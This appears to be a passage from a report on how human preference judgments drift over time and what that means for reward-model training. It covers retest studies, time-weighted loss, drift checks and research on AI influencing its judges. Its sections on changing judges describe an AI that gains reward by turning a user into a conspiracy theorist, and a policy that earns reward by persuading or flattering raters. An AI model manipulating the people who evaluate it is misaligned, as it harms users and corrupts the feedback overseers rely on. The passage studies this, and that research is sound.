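Retests of experts are rare and small. Lin and colleagues had experts rescore some of the business proposals after about three months. 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by a point, and 25% fell by a point. These are all multiples of one-eighth, so there may have been as few as eight scores. The researchers call the changes drift, but without an earlier retest for comparison, they could all be noise.

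In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians re-rate six answers to patients' medical questions at the end of the study, but they say the sample was too small to support any recommendation.

Studies of people who weren't chosen for their expertise show that the consistency of their judgments over time depends a lot on the task. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If the gap had been six months, someone might easily have attributed that figure to drift. Strong preferences were more consistent than slight ones, so the researchers tested their models only on the strong ones. Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) were much more consistent. When they rated pairs of answers again after a substantial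 delay, their ratings changed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, depending on which quality they were rating.

In the most informative retest, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The 404 participants they analysed each completed three to five sessions of 60 pairs over up to two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, in a different layout each time so that people wouldn't recognise them. Repeats within a session, which *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) had already used, show how much people's choices vary before their standard has had much time to change.

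Participants departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the more their models differed. Constant noise wouldn't produce that pattern, but growing carelessness might. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, perhaps because they had decided which ones mattered or because they wanted to finish sooner.

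Instability also made people harder to predict. For participants whose choices and fitted models were both unstable, prediction error was 5–16% higher than for stable participants, and it grew over time.

Noise can affect training even without drift. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) analysed two datasets of human feedback and found that inconsistency was skewed in particular directions, so it didn't cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that some people have no real preference and answer only because the task requires it. That may be true of many quick judgements, but a filter for inconsistency would also remove an expert who changed her mind for a good reason.

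### When a profession's standard changes

A profession's standard can change because new facts emerge, the law changes or different people enter the field. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose giving older comparisons less weight in training. For a reward model, the loss on each pair becomes:

loss = −γ^age × log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here age is the number of time steps since the judgement, with the newest data at zero, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. With monthly steps and a γ of 0.95, a twelve-month-old comparison has a weight of 0.54 (0.95¹²). A γ of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The researchers apply the same weights when training a policy directly on preference pairs.

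A discount of 0.95 reacts slowly to sudden change. Suppose a law firm has collected the same number of comparisons every month for two years, and six months ago a ruling reversed what its lawyers want. Without weighting, the new standard accounts for 25% of the data. A monthly discount of 0.95 only raises its share to 37%, so where the standards conflict, the model will still learn the old one. The new standard gets most of the weight only if the discount is below about 0.90. At 0.80 its share is 74%, but the two years of data then carry only as much weight as five months of fresh comparisons.

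#### Simulated drift

Son and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of language data, each spread over 100 time steps. They measured how often the trained policy's ranking of a pair matched the latest standard.

One experiment used survey questions about global issues. The preferred answers shifted gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Models trained with time-weighting got more than 60% of test pairs right, compared with about 55% for models with ordinary training. Adding the date to each prompt, so that the model could learn the trend, made little difference.

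In another experiment, one reward model labelled the early pairs and a different one labelled the later pairs. The last experiment used scores for helpfulness and safety, and switched from one to the other either suddenly or gradually. Time-weighting raised accuracy by more than 10 points when the switch was gradual, and by up to 20 points when a sudden change came late and affected most of the pairs.

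The experiments simulated all of this drift. The survey answers came from real people, but no country's opinions changed. The other experiments assigned dates to the pairs at random and used models to supply the changing preferences. The results show that the method can recover from a change built into the data, but not that professional standards change in this way.

The simulated changes were also extreme. Son and colleagues note that the two methods performed about equally well when 70% or less of the pairs had changed labels. A new ruling might change which memo is better in far fewer pairs. In the experiments on helpfulness and safety, Son and colleagues set γ using the date of the change, which a real developer might not know.

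Learning a changing standard may also take much more data. With a fixed standard, the usual bound on how far a trained policy falls short of the best one shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), where n is the number of comparisons. The bound for the time-weighted method shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons instead of four times as many.

A judgement's age is a crude guide to whether it is out of date. If an annotator marked down an objection ten years ago for misreading its target, that judgement still holds, but time-weighting discounts it as heavily as an equally old judgement about a statute that has since been repealed. Time-weighting can also make a change of staff look like a change of standard. If a firm has recently hired new annotators, their tastes get extra weight even if nobody has changed their mind.

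### When the AI system changes the judge

An AI system can influence the people whose preferences it tries to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies this with small mathematical models. In one, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. The first exposure is worth −100 by his original preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, for whom each later exposure is worth +100. The total is positive from the third exposure onward, so an AI that maximises the total will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

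Bob would have objected beforehand and will approve afterwards, so it matters which preference counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers:

| What the AI should satisfy | Argument for it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | The person living through a moment should judge it | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| Final preferences | People's views tend to improve with time | Any influence is acceptable if the person approves at the end |
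| Initial preferences | The AI seems to have no reason to change them | They may lock in a view that the person would have outgrown |
| Preferences the person would have had without the AI | People can still develop naturally | The AI can't help them do better than that |
| Preferences at each moment, but only if the AI leaves their development unchanged | It rules out influence | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
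| Preferences at the next step only | The AI can't plan around later changes | Some influence works at once, as clickbait does |
| One privileged set, such as preferences free of bias | It uses the best standard available | Someone has to choose the set |
| Every set the person might come to have, with none worse off than if the AI did nothing | No version of the person loses | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

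Freezing a reward model on a person's initial preferences protects it from later influence, but satisfying those preferences may itself change the person. For example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial wish will push him into poetry and keep him there. Regular retraining may not help either, because a person whose view the AI has entrenched may express the same view again.

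On one interpretation, training a policy against a frozen reward model means optimizing for people's initial preferences, the ones they held before the policy could influence them. Carroll and colleagues liken the usual way of collecting comparisons to optimizing for final preferences, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed what they prefer. A policy can then earn reward by persuading the judge as well as by answering well, which may help explain flattery.

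These examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often. They also assume that the AI knows exactly how people's preferences work and change, which no real system does. The researchers conclude that there may be no definitive answer, but point out that people help one another acceptably without one.

When a reward model scores single critiques, the policy has fewer chances to influence people than a personal assistant does. Still, ten philosophers who rate the policy's critiques every week could come to see its habits as normal. There is almost no field evidence about whether this happens to expert panels.

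One precaution is to record experts' judgments before they see a model's, so that their original view isn't lost. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), annotators picked the four earlier works that a research article most depended on, then saw a model's suggestions and said whether they would revise their choices. The same study found that a language model repeated its own annotations more consistently than people did, but it warns that a consistent model can still have the same bias every time.

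### When a changed rating is learning

An expert persuaded by a good argument should change her rating. Suppose a philosopher gives the infinity objection to utilitarianism a low rating, then raises it after reading an argument that any ordinary act might have endless consequences. If the argument is sound, the new rating is the better label, even if a language model wrote the argument. But the old rating was better if she raised it only because she had read forty fluent critiques making the same objection.

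Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the ratings alone. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about their models: the same mathematics can describe harmful or welcome influence, depending on the situation it is taken to represent. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow legitimate changes of mind and ignore changes caused by tiredness, but that people's choices don't reveal why they changed.

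A developer can ask the expert what changed her mind. A reason about the argument itself is better evidence of learning than a general impression, and it is the only kind of reason that Cooper and colleagues accepted for revising a rating. The developer can then give the reason to other experts, without saying where it came from, and see whether they change their ratings too. This isn't conclusive, since a bad argument can persuade several people, but it tests the reason separately from exposure to the policy.

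How to correct an old rating depends on why the expert's judgment changed. If she had missed something, she should replace the rating. If she has adopted a new criterion, she should also re-rate the earlier answers it affects, or the dataset will mix two standards. If the law has changed, the developer can keep the old rating but should record which version of the law it was based on.

### Checks for drift

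The most useful check is a set of anchor items, answers or pairs that experts judge again on a schedule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for annotators whose labels change over time. But calibration can do harm if it trains experts to return to a standard they had good reason to abandon. Paying experts to repeat their earlier answers would have the same effect. It is better to measure the change before deciding whether to correct it.

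A law firm could set up the check like this:

1. Choose the anchors at random before anyone rates them, since memos picked for their high ratings will tend to score lower next time.
2. Have the lawyers judge some anchors again after a week and others after six months. Hide their earlier choices and reverse the order of each pair.
3. Each year, have lawyers who are new to the project judge the same anchors.
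4. Keep some of the original lawyers away from the policy's memos.

If the original lawyers' choices change but each year's newcomers choose as the previous year's did, something about the project probably caused the change. If only the lawyers who read the policy's memos have changed, the policy is the likely cause. If the newcomers' choices change as well, the profession's standards have probably changed. Small groups of lawyers differ by chance, so these comparisons would need many lawyers.

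The schedule is practical for quick comparisons. If ten lawyers split the 480 pairs needed at each interval and spend two minutes on each pair, each lawyer works for about an hour and a half per round. If the pairs are philosophical critiques that take ten minutes to judge, each of ten judges would need eight hours.

An expert who scores consistently may still be applying the wrong standard. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". She would pass every retest, so the firm should also ask its lawyers what they think the criteria mean.

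Every label should record its date, the judge's identity, the version of the instructions, the source of the answer and whether the judge had seen a model's opinion. Time-weighting requires the dates. To choose the discount factor γ, a developer can hold out the latest month's comparisons, train on the rest with several values of γ and keep the one that best predicts the held-out comparisons. If a γ of 1 does as well as the others, there is no reason to discount older judgements.

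The developer should also retrain the reward model on a schedule, perhaps every six months, and sooner if the law changes or the anchors show a clear shift. Before each round, the developer should test the current reward model on new judgements of old answers. If accuracy on these has fallen by more than noise would explain, the standard has probably changed. If it has fallen only on the policy's latest answers, it's more likely that the reward model hasn't seen answers like them. Some of the new judgements should come from experts who haven't been reading the policy's work, or retraining could build the policy's influence into the next reward model.
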